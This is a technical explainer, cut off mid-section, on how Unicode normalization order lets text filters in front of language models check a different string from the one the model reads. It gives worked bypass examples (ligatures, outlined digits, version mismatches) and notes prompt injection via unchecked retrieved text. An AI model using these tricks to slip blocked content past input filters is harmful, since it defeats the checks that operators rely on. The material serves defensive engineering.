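# Unicode normalization order and text filters in language model input pipelines

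## How text travels from a user to a language model

Unicode normalization rewrites text so that strings the Unicode Standard defines as equivalent become identical. Unicode, which nearly all current software uses, assigns numbers to characters and often allows more than one way to write the same thing. An accented letter, for instance, can be a single character or a plain letter followed by a separate accent. The two strings look almost the same on a screen, but they are unequal when a program compares them.

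A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many applications that use a language model put a filter in front of it, which accepts or rejects text, for example to keep out certain words, personal data or hidden instructions. Other stages rewrite the text, often by normalizing it. If normalization changes a message after the filter has accepted it, the model receives a string that the filter has not checked.

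### Code points, glyphs and encodings

A computer stores text as numbers. The number that Unicode assigns to a character is its code point. Programmers write it in hexadecimal after the prefix U+, often followed by the character's official name, as in U+0061 LATIN SMALL LETTER A. Code points run from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, a total of 1,114,112, according to *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard. Some stand for characters that are not visible, such as format characters, which normally display nothing themselves but affect the characters next to them.

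A glyph is the shape that appears on the screen. Unicode assigns code points to characters and leaves glyphs to font designers. Characters and glyphs do not correspond one to one. An Arabic letter changes its glyph with its position in the word, but its code point usually stays the same. A font may draw f and i as one joined shape although the text still contains two characters. What looks like one character may also consist of several code points. Letters of different scripts have separate code points even where they look alike, so programs treat the Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430) as different characters. A reader therefore cannot tell from the screen alone which code points a word contains.

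Software has to turn code points into fixed-size units to store or send them. Unicode defines three encoding forms for this. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per code point, with a single byte for each ASCII character (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation). UTF-16 uses one or two 16-bit units, and UTF-32 uses one 32-bit unit. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM*, UTF-8 is the most common form on the web, while Java and Windows use UTF-16. Python 3 presents strings to the programmer as sequences of code points. A single message can easily pass through all of these representations within one company's systems.

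The two-unit case in UTF-16 causes many programming errors. Unicode began as a 16-bit code with room for 65,536 code points. When that proved too small, version 2.0 (1996) extended the range and reserved 2,048 code points, called surrogates, that never represent a character on their own. A surrogate pair consists of one surrogate from the first half (D800 to DBFF) followed by one from the second half (DC00 to DFFF), and it encodes a single code point above U+FFFF. The 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 possible pairs and the original 65,536 code points add up to Unicode's total of 1,114,112.

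UTF-16 encodes the smiling cat emoji, U+1F63A, as a pair of 16-bit units. Subtracting 10000 (hexadecimal) from the code point leaves F63A, which fits into 20 bits. The upper ten bits are 3D and the lower ten are 23A. Adding the first to D800 and the second to DC00 gives the pair D83D DE3A. In UTF-8 the same emoji takes four bytes, F0 9F 98 BA. Its length is therefore 1 in Python, 2 in Java and 4 in a program that counts bytes, so a rule such as "inspect the first 500 characters" can cover a different stretch of text in each.

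Well-formed text can be converted between the three encoding forms without loss, because each form has exactly one way to write a given sequence of code points. An unpaired surrogate is not well formed, and a converter that follows the standard must treat it as an error.

### One word, two strings

Encodings are only one source of variety. The word *café* has two spellings that differ in their code points, before any question of bytes comes up:

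| | é as one character | e with a combining accent |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | café | café |
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| Length in Python | 4 | 5 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |

Both spellings are correct Unicode. The keyboard, the operating system or the source document determines which one a program receives, and users normally don't know which one they have typed. An ordinary comparison checks the two strings number by number, finds E9 in one where the other has 65, and returns "not equal". A search for the first spelling will therefore not find the second. Unicode defines the two as equivalent, and normalization can convert either into the other, but a program has to apply it explicitly.

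*Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body W3C, treats this as a general problem of matching text. It adds a case in which the result depends on the program doing the search. An XML document may contain the word *suçon* with the ç written as a numeric escape, a short code that stands for the character. A search for *suçon* fails in a plain text editor, which does not expand the escape, but succeeds in an XML browser, which expands it first.

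### The stages of a pipeline

A user's message passes through a series of programs before it reaches the model, and these programs usually come from different suppliers. Products differ, but the following order is typical.

| Stage | How the text can change | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Bytes become a string; escapes become characters | Authors of the web framework and its libraries |
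| Cleaning | Trimming, lower-casing, removal of characters, normalization | Application developer |
| Filter | Acceptance or rejection; sometimes masking or rephrasing | Application developer or filter vendor |
| Template | Joining with instructions, documents and earlier messages | Model publisher for the format, developer for the content |
| Tokenizer | Possible rewriting, then cutting into numbered units | Model publisher |
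| Model | None; it reads the numbers | Model publisher or hosting company |

Suppose a user asks a restaurant's assistant "Is the café open?", with the é encoded as two code points. The browser sends the question as UTF-8 bytes, probably inside a message in JSON, a common format for data on the web. The server decodes the bytes, and a JSON parser replaces any escapes with the characters they stand for. If the bytes are malformed, the result depends on the decoder. For example, the byte C3 starts a two-byte sequence in UTF-8 and must be followed by a byte of a particular pattern, which is missing in 63 61 C3 66 65. A decoder that conforms to the Unicode standard can report an error, drop the stray byte (giving *cafe*), or substitute the replacement character U+FFFD (giving *ca�fe*).

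Developers have the most control over the cleaning stage. A few lines of code strip spaces from the ends of the text and remove markup, and may also delete invisible characters or normalize the text. These steps are mostly harmless, but in some languages they can change the meaning of a word. The W3C gives the example of two Persian words, meaning "alone" and "bodies", that differ only by an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner. Deleting that character turns "bodies" into "alone".

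The text then reaches the filter, which is called a "rail" in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for such checks. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can reject a message or alter it, for instance to mask sensitive data. A filter that alters the message is also a rewriting stage, so any earlier check ran on an older version of the text.

The filter may also run as a separate service. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents two endpoints. One checks a message without calling the model, and the other checks the message, generates an answer and checks that too. With the first, the application gets a verdict back and must then send the text to the model itself, and nothing guarantees that it sends the same string. If a developer normalizes the message for only one of the two calls, the filter checks a different version from the one the model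 receives.

The template turns a chat application's list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", into a single piece of text. The required formats differ widely between models, so Hugging Face, which runs a large public collection of models and publishes widely used software for them, makes the template part of the tokenizer (*Templates for Chat Models*). The template places markers around each message, and some templates also trim spaces. After this step, the user's question is part of a longer string.

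The tokenizer cuts this string into the numbered units, or tokens, that the model reads. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists four steps: a normalizer rewrites the raw text, a pre-tokenizer splits it into word-like pieces, the core algorithm divides these into smaller units and looks up their numbers, and a post-processor adds special tokens. Only the core algorithm is mandatory. But Hugging Face's *Components* lists normalizers that apply the Unicode forms, lower-case the text or remove accents, and it allows the pre-tokenizer to modify the string as well. Depending on the model, the é in the question's *café* may therefore arrive as two code points, as one, or as a plain e. All of this happens after the filter has run. When an application calls a hosted model, it also happens on another company's machines, where the developer may be unable to inspect it.

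The model receives a sequence of tokens to continue. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that chat models also continue a single sequence, which contains the whole conversation. The model has no access to the original bytes or to the string that the filter accepted.

### Text that does not come from the user

The user's message is often the smaller part of what a model reads. Many applications search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Others let the model call tools, such as a calendar or a web search, and feed the results back to it. This added text may come from strangers. Meta defines prompt injection as what happens when untrusted data from third parties and users is combined in the same context window, the text a model can read at one time, and causes the model to carry out instructions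 the developer never intended.

Text from files and web pages typically joins the pipeline at the template, after the developer has cleaned and checked the user's message. A program that extracts text from a PDF file may return the letters "fi" as a single ligature character. A web page can contain escapes, which the parser may or may not expand. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes retrieval rails, which check retrieved passages, and execution rails, which check tool calls with their arguments and results. The same page notes that input and output rails are the most common. If an application has only those two, a retrieved document can reach the model unchecked.

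### Two kinds of filter

A string-matching filter compares the text with a list of words or with patterns (regular expressions). It is fast, and a reviewer can work out in advance exactly which strings it rejects. But it matches literally, so if the list contains *café* with é as one code point, the five-code-point spelling, which uses e followed by a combining accent, gets through unless an earlier stage has converted the text and the list to the same form.

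The other kind is a trained classifier, usually a small model, that has learned from labelled examples to score text. The application rejects any text whose score passes a threshold. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for attempts to subvert a model's instructions, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. A classifier can recognise an unwanted request even if its wording isn't on any list. Whether it recognises unusual spellings depends on its training and its tokenizer, so a reviewer has to test it.

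A classifier also has its own tokenizer. The sample code in Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* imports a tokenizer together with the classifier, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* states that the developers modified the tokenizer so that inserted spaces and broken-up words do less harm to the result. A consistent check requires giving the classifier and the language model the same string, but this is not sufficient, because models from different families split the string into tokens by different rules.

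### Notation

Three letters are enough to describe the order of stages in a pipeline. Let *s* be a string.

- N is a normalizer, and N(*s*) is the string it returns.
- F is a filter, and F(*s*) is either "accept" or "reject".
- C(*s*) is what the consumer makes of *s*. The consumer is the program or model that acts on the text after the filter has accepted it.

For some consumers, C is exact. A file system that ignores case opens the same file for *Menu* and *menu*, so C(*Menu*) = C(*menu*) although the strings differ. C is less exact for a language model, because we can compute the tokens exactly but can only infer how the model interprets them from its behaviour.

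A pipeline that checks the text before normalizing it computes F(*s*) and then acts on C(N(*s*)). If it normalizes first and passes the result to both stages, it computes F(N(*s*)) instead and still acts on C(N(*s*)). Real pipelines usually contain several normalizers, one in the cleaning code, perhaps another in the filter service and a third in the tokenizer. A diagram with a single box labeled "input filter" doesn't show where these normalizers run, so for each such box a reviewer has to find out which version of the text the filter checked.

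## What Unicode normalization changes and what it leaves alone

Normalization, written N above, can mean any of four functions, which differ considerably in how much of a text they change. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), formally Unicode Standard Annex #15, describes all four, and its August 2026 edition belongs to Unicode 18.0. Each function uses one of two definitions of string equivalence.

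### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

Two strings are canonically equivalent if they represent the same characters and should look and behave alike when displayed correctly. The two spellings of *café* are equivalent in this sense. A q with a dot above and a dot below is equivalent whichever dot comes first in the string, and a Korean syllable stored as a single code point is equivalent to the same syllable stored as separate letters. Some equivalent pairs are duplicate characters. For example, Unicode contains both the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9) because it took over characters from older character sets that overlapped.

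Compatibility equivalence covers all canonically equivalent strings. It also covers strings that represent the same characters but may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as the superscript ⁵ and the digit 5, or the ligature ﬃ and the letters f, f and i. These differences are sometimes only decorative, but sometimes they carry meaning.

For each kind of equivalence there is one form that takes characters apart and one that puts them together again afterwards:

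| | Taken apart | Put together again |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical equivalence | NFD | NFC |
| Compatibility equivalence | NFKD | NFKC |

NF stands for "normalization form", D for decomposition and C for composition. The K stands for "compatibility", since C already had a meaning.

### The algorithm

All four forms begin by decomposing the text. The Unicode Character Database, a set of data files published with every version of Unicode, gives many characters a decomposition mapping, which lists one or more characters that replace the original. NFD and NFC use only the canonical mappings, while NFKD and NFKC also use the compatibility mappings. The normalizer applies the mappings repeatedly because a replacement may have its own mapping. For example, the angstrom sign (U+212B) becomes the letter Å (U+00C5), which then becomes A (U+0041) and a combining ring (U+030A). A character without a mapping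 stays as it is. The normalizer calculates the decompositions of the 11,172 precomposed Korean syllables instead of looking them up, because the syllables follow a regular pattern of 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings (27 consonants or none).

The next step puts accents and other combining marks into a fixed order. The Unicode core specification assigns every code point a combining class, a number from 0 to 254. Letters, digits and most other characters have class 0. Ordinary marks above a letter have class 230, ordinary marks below it have 220, and the cedilla has 202. The normalizer swaps two neighbouring marks if both have a class above 0 and the left one has the higher number, repeating this until no such pair remains.

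The sequence ḋ (U+1E0B) followed by a combining dot below (U+0323) decomposes into d, dot above (class 230), dot below (class 220). The lower class must come first, so the normalizer swaps the marks and gets d, dot below, dot above. Marks of the same class keep their order, because two accents above a letter stack outwards and reversing them would change how the letter looks. An e with a macron and then a grave accent therefore remains distinct from an e with a grave and then a macron.

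NFD and NFKD are complete at this point, while NFC and NFKC continue with recomposition. Starting with the second character, the normalizer looks back from each character to the nearest preceding character of class 0. If Unicode has a single character canonically equivalent to the pair, and no mark between them blocks the combination, that character replaces the pair. A mark blocks a later one if its class is equal or higher. In the example, d and the dot below combine into ḍ (U+1E0D). Unicode has no single character for ḍ with a dot above, so the dot above stays separate. The text began as ḋ (U+1E0B) plus a dot below and ends as ḍ plus a dot above. It should look the same on the screen, but a program that searches for U+1E0B will find it only in the original.

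Recomposition uses only canonical equivalence, even in NFKC, so NFKC splits the ligature in *oﬃce* into plain letters but never combines plain letters into a ligature. A few characters with canonical mappings also stay decomposed. For instance, NFC turns the Devanagari letter qa (U+0958) into two code points because Unicode excludes it from recomposition. NFC is therefore not always the shortest form of a text, and it can make a string up to three times as long.

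### One word in four forms

The French word *officié* ("officiated") contains an accent and the letters ffi, which fonts and PDF files often join. In this example, a program delivers the word with the ligature ﬃ and with é as two code points. The table omits the U+ prefix.

| Version | Code points | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 006F FB03 0063 0069 0065 0301 | 6 |
| NFD | 006F FB03 0063 0069 0065 0301 | 6 |
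| NFC | 006F FB03 0063 0069 00E9 | 5 |
| NFKD | 006F 0066 0066 0069 0063 0069 0065 0301 | 8 |
| NFKC | 006F 0066 0066 0069 0063 0069 00E9 | 7 |

NFD leaves this input unchanged because it is already in that form. Typing the word on a French keyboard normally produces the seven code points in the last row, so a word list entry typed this way matches only the NFKC version. Applying NFKD to both the list and the message makes them match, but applying NFC to both doesn't, because it leaves the ligature in the message.

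Three characters in the whole standard have four different results, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, a page of frequently asked questions. One of them is ẛ (U+1E9B), an old-fashioned long s with a dot above:

| Form | Result for ẛ |
|---|---|
| NFC | U+1E9B |
| NFD | U+017F U+0307 |
| NFKC | U+1E61 |
| NFKD | U+0073 U+0307 |

This makes ẛ a useful test for a component documented only as "normalizing Unicode". If ẛ comes back unchanged, the component applies either NFC or no normalization. Testing a decomposed é distinguishes the two, because NFC would combine it into a single code point.

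### What compatibility normalization folds

To fold characters means to treat variants as one by rewriting them all in the same way. The canonical forms do this only for different encodings of the same character. NFKC and NFKD also fold the following kinds:

| Kind | Example | Result in NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters and digits | Ａ (U+FF21) | A |
| Half-width Japanese letters | ｶ (U+FF76) | カ (U+30AB) |
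| Ligatures | ﬁ (U+FB01) | fi |
| Superscripts and subscripts | ⁵ (U+2075), ₉ (U+2089) | 5, 9 |
| Circled letters and digits | ① (U+2460) | 1 |
| Mathematical letters | 𝐀 (U+1D400) | A |
| Fractions | ¼ (U+00BC) | 1⁄4 (U+0031 U+2044 U+0034) |
| Roman numerals | Ⅳ (U+2163) | IV |
| Words squeezed into a square | ㌀ (U+3300) | アパート |
| Arabic letters with a fixed shape | ﻉ (U+FEC9) | ع (U+0639) |
| Special spaces | no-break space (U+00A0) | ordinary space |

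Full-width letters fill the same square as a Chinese character and are common in Japanese text. The mathematical letters are copies of the alphabet in bold, italic, script and other styles. The Unicode Character Database labels most of these groups. The labels, which GNU lists in its documentation, include "wide" and "narrow" for widths, "super" and "sub" for raised and lowered characters, "circle", "square", "fraction", and "compat" for whatever has no more specific label. A developer can use them to write a normalizer that makes fewer changes, for example one that folds widths and ligatures but leaves superscripts alone. Its output is not NFKC, so Unicode's guarantees for the standard forms don't cover it.

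Compatibility normalization converts ¼ to the digits 1 and 4 separated by a fraction slash (U+2044), which is a different character from the keyboard slash (U+002F). The annex's overview hides this difference by printing the example as 1/4. A pattern written with the keyboard slash will not match a normalized ¼, so a filter that should catch both needs an additional replacement rule.

Folding can also lengthen a text. The Arabic code point U+FDFA stands for an entire religious phrase, and NFKC turns it into 18 code points, the largest expansion in the standard. Measured in UTF-8 bytes, the factor is 11, because the original character already takes three bytes. A text that passes a limit of 1,000 code points can therefore have up to 18,000 after NFKC.

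### What stays as it is

None of the four forms changes upper case to lower case. A full-width Ａ becomes A, not a, so a filter that should ignore case has to convert case in a separate step.

Normalization also preserves accents, so *café* and *cafe* remain different words in every form. Some developers remove accents by applying NFKD and then deleting all combining marks, which works for é but not for ø or ł, because Unicode defines no decomposition for those two letters.

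Normalization does not convert the Cyrillic а to the Latin a it resembles, so *cafe* with a Cyrillic а is still a mixed-script word after NFKC. Unicode's technical standard UTS #39 has a table for comparing such lookalike characters, but none of the normalization forms uses it. Normalization also leaves the digits of other scripts unchanged, so the Arabic-Indic digit four (٤) does not become 4.

NFKC changes some symbols but not others that look similar. For example, it turns ① into 1 but leaves ❶ (U+2776), a white digit on a black disc, unchanged. According to the Unicode Consortium, some characters could have had a compatibility mapping but, for historical reasons, never got one. Its stability policy now forbids adding the missing mappings. Reviewers can't tell from a character's appearance whether NFKC will change it, so they have to look it up or run the function.

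Most invisible characters also pass through all four forms unchanged. A decomposition mapping always yields at least one character, so normalization can replace a character but never simply delete it. The zero-width space (U+200B), the soft hyphen (U+00AD) and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner have no mapping and stay in place. The tag characters (from U+E0020) also have no mapping. They are invisible counterparts to the printable ASCII characters, and emoji use them to encode the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. A few invisible characters have a compatibility mapping, but the result may also be invisible. For example, the Hangul filler U+3164 becomes U+1160, another filler.

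An invisible character can also prevent a normalization change. If a zero-width non-joiner stands between e and a combining acute accent, NFC leaves all three code points in place instead of combining the letter and accent into é, because the non-joiner has combining class 0 and blocks the combination. A filter that matches the plain word has to remove such characters itself.

### What the standard guarantees

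The annex's most important design goal is uniqueness. If *x* and *y* are canonically equivalent, then NFC(*x*) = NFC(*y*) and NFD(*x*) = NFD(*y*). If they are compatibility equivalent, the same is true of NFKC and NFKD. Software can therefore test whether two strings are equivalent by normalizing both and comparing the results code point by code point. Both must be normalized to the same form, because a word-list entry that still contains the ligature ﬃ, for example, can never match a text in NFKC.

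All four forms are also idempotent, meaning that applying the same form twice gives the same result as applying it once. Between Unicode 3.0 and 4.0.1, a few sequences that don't occur in meaningful text were exceptions, but the Consortium has since corrected the definition. If text is normalized before it reaches the filter, applying the same form again at a later stage doesn't change it, provided both stages use the same Unicode data.

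For different forms in succession, the Unicode Consortium gives a rule that replaces any chain with a single normalization. The chain amounts to a compatibility form if at least one of its members is a compatibility form, and it ends up composed or decomposed according to its last member. Suppose the cleaning code applies NFKC, a database then stores the text in NFD, and the tokenizer applies NFC. The model receives exactly what a single NFKC would have produced:

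NFC(NFD(NFKC(*s*))) = NFKC(*s*)

If the cleaning step and the tokenizer apply the same normalization form, a filter that reads the text between them checks the same string that the model gets. If the cleaning code applies NFC and the tokenizer applies NFKC, the model gets NFKC text, but the filter sees only NFC text, which still contains any ligatures and full-width letters. This holds only for the four standard forms, and only if no other operation, such as deleting characters or joining two normalized strings, comes between the two normalizations.

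All four normalization forms leave ASCII text unchanged, and NFC also leaves Latin-1 text (the first 256 code points) unchanged. Test messages in plain English therefore cannot show whether a pipeline normalizes text, which form it uses, or at which stage it does so.

The last guarantee is that normalizing a string gives the same result in every version of Unicode from 4.1 onward that includes all the string's characters. The Consortium restricts what it may add later to keep this guarantee. It gives the example of Q with a caron (ˇ), which currently needs two code points. If a future version added a single character for it, NFC would still produce the two code points, so text normalized earlier would remain in NFC.

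### When two stages carry different Unicode versions

The guarantee does not cover characters added to Unicode after the version a library supports. A normalizer treats an unassigned code point as a character with no mapping and class 0, so it leaves the code point unchanged. If a later version of Unicode assigns a character with a mapping to that code point, a newer library will change text that the older one left unchanged.

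A harmless example is the outlined digit six added in Unicode 16.0, which has a compatibility mapping to the ordinary 6, according to the reference page *Unicode Character "𜳶" U+1CCF6 Outlined Digit Six*. Suppose a hotel's assistant must not discuss room 6, and its filter rejects messages that contain "room 6". The cleaning code applies NFKC with Unicode 15 data, and the tokenizer applies NFKC with Unicode 16 data. A guest writes the room number with the outlined digit.

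| Stage | Unicode data | Text after the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning (NFKC) | 15 | room + U+1CCF6 |
| Filter | | unchanged; accepted |
| Tokenizer (NFKC) | 16 | room 6 |

The developer normalized the text before checking it, as usually advised, and both normalizers apply NFKC. But they use different Unicode versions, so N(N(*s*)) = N(*s*) does not hold for this message, and the model receives a string that the filter would have rejected. A configuration review that records only "NFKC" for each stage will miss the version mismatch.

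The problem disappears if the cleaning code has the newer normalizer and the tokenizer has the older one. The cleaning code then turns the outlined digit into 6, and the filter rejects the message. The normalizer that runs before the filter should therefore use Unicode data at least as recent as that of any normalizer that runs after it. This is hard to enforce when the tokenizer runs on another company's machines.

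An older library gives class 0 to combining marks it doesn't recognize, so it doesn't sort them among the other marks. If one sits between a letter and its accent, it keeps the two from combining. A newer library that normalizes the text after the filter has run may reorder the marks and combine the letter with its accent.

New versions of Unicode appear about once a year. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), the edition for Unicode 17.0, is dated 30 July 2025, and the edition for 18.0 followed on 12 August 2026. A server that isn't updated for two years will probably fall two versions behind. Only a small share of new characters have mappings that matter to a word filter, so the effect on ordinary users is negligible, but someone looking for a gap in the filter can find the relevant characters in the public data files.

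Where this risk is unacceptable, an application can use the standard's stricter procedure, the Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings. It works like ordinary normalization but stops with an error if it finds a code point that is unassigned in its version of Unicode. A string that passes will never change when the same form is applied again by any conformant library, older or newer, back to Unicode 4.1. The idea goes back to a 2006 proposal, in which the Unicode Consortium noted that implementers were often unclear about what the stability guarantees meant. In the hotel's case, the cleaning code would reject the outlined digit and stop the message. But the application would also reject every emoji newer than its Unicode data, which a consumer service will probably find hard to explain to its users.

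Normalizers that use the same Unicode version can still disagree, because libraries can contain errors. Unicode 16.0 introduced characters in three scripts, Kirat Rai, Tulu-Tigalari and Gurung Khema, that are in NFC on their own but change when they follow certain other characters. The algorithm did not change, but fast implementations often skip characters that seem already normalized, and the Unicode Consortium warns that such shortcuts can now produce wrong results. The Consortium publishes a test file, NormalizationTest.txt, that every conformant normalizer must pass. Running a pipeline's normalizers against the same edition of this file is an easy way to find disagreements.

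### Why NFKC is not a safe default

NFKC is attractive for a filter because it merges the most character variants. But the annex states that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". They erase distinctions that may be essential to the text's meaning, and nobody can recover the original from the result.

Superscripts show the damage most clearly. If a student asks a tutoring assistant for the value of 2⁵, which is 32, NFKC turns the superscript into an ordinary digit and the model receives a question about 25, with no sign that there was an exponent. Similarly, 10⁻³ becomes 10−3, which reads as a subtraction. In a recipe, 1¼ cups of flour becomes 11⁄4 cups, or eleven quarters, because the whole number 1 now runs into the 1 of the fraction. If a mathematical text uses a bold **x** for a vector and a plain x for its length, NFKC makes the two identical when the bold letter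 has a mathematical code point.

The annex compares applying the compatibility forms to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps in finding a word but which one would not do to every document before reading it. It also notes that markup can preserve a distinction that would otherwise disappear. If the cleaning code rewrites 2⁵ as 2^5 before applying NFKC, the exponent survives, but the developer has to write such a rule for each kind of notation the application needs.

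The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern. Identifiers such as user names and file names are short and can do without superscripts. A message to a language model is general text, but the filter in front of the model often needs NFKC for the same reasons as a program that checks user names. If the developer gives the NFKC version to both the filter and the model, the filter checks what the model reads, but the tutoring assistant gets the student's question about 2⁵ wrong because NFKC turns it into 25. If only the filter receives the NFKC version, the model can answer the question, but the filter has approved a different string from the one the model reads.

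## Checking text before it is normalized

In an order error, the application checks the text before a later stage normalizes it, so the filter may approve a different string from the one the consumer uses. Depending on which component normalizes the text and when, this difference can be harmless or can let through what the developer wanted to stop.

### Why the order matters

Many consumers normalize their own input, including models whose tokenizer has a normalizer. What such a consumer makes of a string *s* is

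C(*s*) = D(N(*s*))

where D is whatever the consumer does with the normalized text. D could be the delivery of an email or a model's answer to a question. The application's rules permit some results of D and forbid others. A filter F is correct for D if it accepts a string *t* only when D(*t*) is a permitted result. It may reject too much (a filter that rejects everything is correct in this sense), but it never accepts a string that leads to a forbidden result.

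If the filter checks the normalized text, its correctness is enough:

- F accepts N(*s*).
- F is correct for D, so D(N(*s*)) is permitted.
- The consumer computes exactly D(N(*s*)), so C(*s*) is permitted.

If the filter checks the raw text, the argument breaks off:

- F accepts *s*.
- F is correct for D, so D(*s*) is permitted.
- The consumer computes D(N(*s*)), and F has established nothing about that unless N(*s*) = *s*.

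Normalizing text after it has been checked can produce a forbidden string, as the following example shows. A bakery's waffle iron is broken, so its ordering assistant uses a filter that rejects any message containing *waffle*. A customer copies the word from a PDF menu that stores the letters ffl as a single ligature (U+FB04), and one stage of the pipeline applies NFKC.

| | Check, then normalize | Normalize, then check |
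|---|---|---|
| Text received | One waﬄe, please | One waﬄe, please |
| First step | Filter finds no *waffle* and accepts | NFKC gives "One waffle, please" |
| Second step | NFKC gives "One waffle, please" | Filter finds *waffle* and rejects |
| Text the model reads | One waffle, please | None |

Four lines of Python reproduce the difference:

```python
import unicodedata
s = "One wa\uFB04e, please"
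print("waffle" in s)                                  # False
print("waffle" in unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", s))   # True
```

Testing the filter, the word list and the normalizer separately would not reveal the error, because each works as documented. The canonical forms can also cause this error, for example if the filter runs first and the tokenizer's NFC step then changes the unlisted spelling of *café* to the listed one.

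Once the filter has accepted N(*s*), the application can pass on either *s* or N(*s*). The consumer normalizes what it receives and gets N(*s*) either way, because N is idempotent. The last step of the proof fails if the filter and the consumer use different normalizations.

For some filters the order makes no difference. If F accepts only strings that N leaves unchanged, checking *s* amounts to checking N(*s*). A rule that a booking code may contain only ASCII letters and digits has this property, because all four normalization forms leave ASCII unchanged. A blocklist lacks this property because it accepts everything that isn't listed. An ASCII rule is usually too strict for chat messages, since it would reject *café* and every emoji.

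The proof uses no property of Unicode, so N can stand for any rewriting, including the decoding of bytes. *CWE-176*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, lists a May 2026 case involving protobufjs, a JavaScript library that reads a binary data format. The library accepted overlong UTF-8, which uses more bytes than necessary to encode a character and which the Unicode standard forbids. An application that searched the raw bytes for a particular character could miss it, because the character appeared only after decoding.

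An order error can also occur inside a single component. The Python library html-sanitizer cleans HTML by keeping only approved elements. According to Vulners, a search service for vulnerability records, the library's default setting applied NFKC after this cleaning. NFKC turns some characters into angle brackets, so text that contained no tags during cleaning could contain unapproved ones afterwards (CVE-2024-34078).

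### The opposite mistake

A developer who knows about the order error may normalize a copy of each message for the filter and give the model the original. This keeps the exponent in a student's question about 2⁵. If the consumer normalizes its input the same way, the check is valid, as the proof shows. If it doesn't normalize, the filter has checked N(*s*) but the consumer acts on D(*s*).

This is safe if and only if D(*s*) is permitted whenever D(N(*s*)) is permitted, which means that normalization must never make a forbidden text look like a permitted one.

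For a blocklist of ordinary words, the condition nearly always holds. A message that contains *waffle* in plain letters still contains it after NFKC, and the filter also catches the spelling with the ligature, so it rejects more than it would if it checked the raw text. A small exception occurs when a combining acute accent follows the word. NFKC merges the accent with the final e, and a search for *waffle* fails because the text now contains *wafflé*. The raw text still contains the six plain letters, and a model might well read them as the blocked word. NFKD avoids this problem by leaving the e separate.

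The condition fails if the rule depends on a distinction that normalization erases. For example, a calculator for young children might have a filter that evaluates each expression and rejects results above 30. A pupil enters 2⁵, NFKC turns it into 25, and the filter accepts it. The calculator receives the original expression, reads the superscript as an exponent and shows 32. The filter would have rejected the original expression if it had received it.

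Allowlists, which name what the application accepts, carry a similar risk. If an assistant may open only *menu.txt*, a request for *ｍenu.txt*, with a full-width m, passes a check on an NFKC-normalized copy of the name. A file system that receives the original name and doesn't normalize it will look for a different file. Normalizing the copy makes a blocklist reject more strings but an allowlist accept more, so each additional string the allowlist accepts must be harmless to the consumer in its raw form.

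For example, UserCheck, which sells email validation, advises its customers to store two versions of each email address. The application compares the normalized version with existing accounts but sends mail to the address as the user submitted it. This is reasonable at registration, but at sign-in it would be dangerous to look up an account by the normalized address and then send a sign-in link to the address just entered, because that address may belong to someone else. The application should send the link to the address stored with the account.

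Fedify, a library for social network servers that exchange posts through the ActivityPub protocol, had the opposite flaw in how it handled signatures. According to the GitHub advisory on CVE-2026-42462, reproduced in GCVE's vulnerability list *CWE-180*, Fedify verified each signature against a canonical form of the message, a graph of the statements in it, but then processed the message as it had arrived. Because many different documents can represent the same graph, an attacker could rearrange a signed message so that its signature remained valid but servers interpreted it differently. For instance, a server might ignore an outer action and carry out the one inside it.

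The people who reported the flaw recommended rejecting three keywords that make such rearrangements possible and that they had never seen in real messages. Because a sender can give these keywords other names, they added that a server should look for them only after converting the message to the server's own vocabulary.

If a developer doesn't know whether the consumer normalizes, the filter can check both versions and reject the message if either fails.

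### Normalizing the blocklist

The blocklist needs the same normalization as the messages. NFKC turns the telephone symbol ℡ (U+2121) into the letters TEL. If the application normalizes each message before the check but the blocklist still contains ℡, that entry never matches, because every ℡ in a message has already become TEL. The filter reports no error, and the list looks complete.

An entry *b* that isn't in normalized form, so that N(*b*) ≠ *b*, cannot occur in a normalized message N(*s*), because any piece cut from a normalized string is itself normalized. A short script can find these entries by comparing each entry in the list with its normalized version. Normalizing the whole list whenever the program loads it is simpler, using the same function and Unicode data as for the messages.

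Normalization can also make an entry broader than its author intended. It turns the rare symbol ℡ into the letters TEL, which a filter that ignores case will find in *hotel* and *pastel*. Matching only whole words prevents these matches. In general, a reviewer should read the normalized list, since that is the version the filter uses.

Normalizing the source text of a regular expression can change its meaning. The full-width question mark ？ (U+FF1F) is an ordinary character in a pattern, but NFKC turns it into ?, which makes the preceding character optional. A pattern for *ok？* would then match every *o* in the text. The developer should normalize the literal text first, then escape any special characters, and then assemble the pattern.

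A blocklist can fail even when its entries are normalized, if the program that receives the text treats more spellings as equal than the filter does. In July 2026, for example, the developers of the programming environment JupyterLab fixed a blocklist that simplified package names less thoroughly than the installer did, according to GCVE.

### The Auth.js flaw of July 2026

Auth.js, also known as NextAuth.js, is an open-source library that handles sign-in for web applications. It lets users sign in with an emailed link instead of a password. The user enters an address, the application sends a link to it, and anyone who opens the link gets into the account, so security depends on the email reaching the right mailbox.

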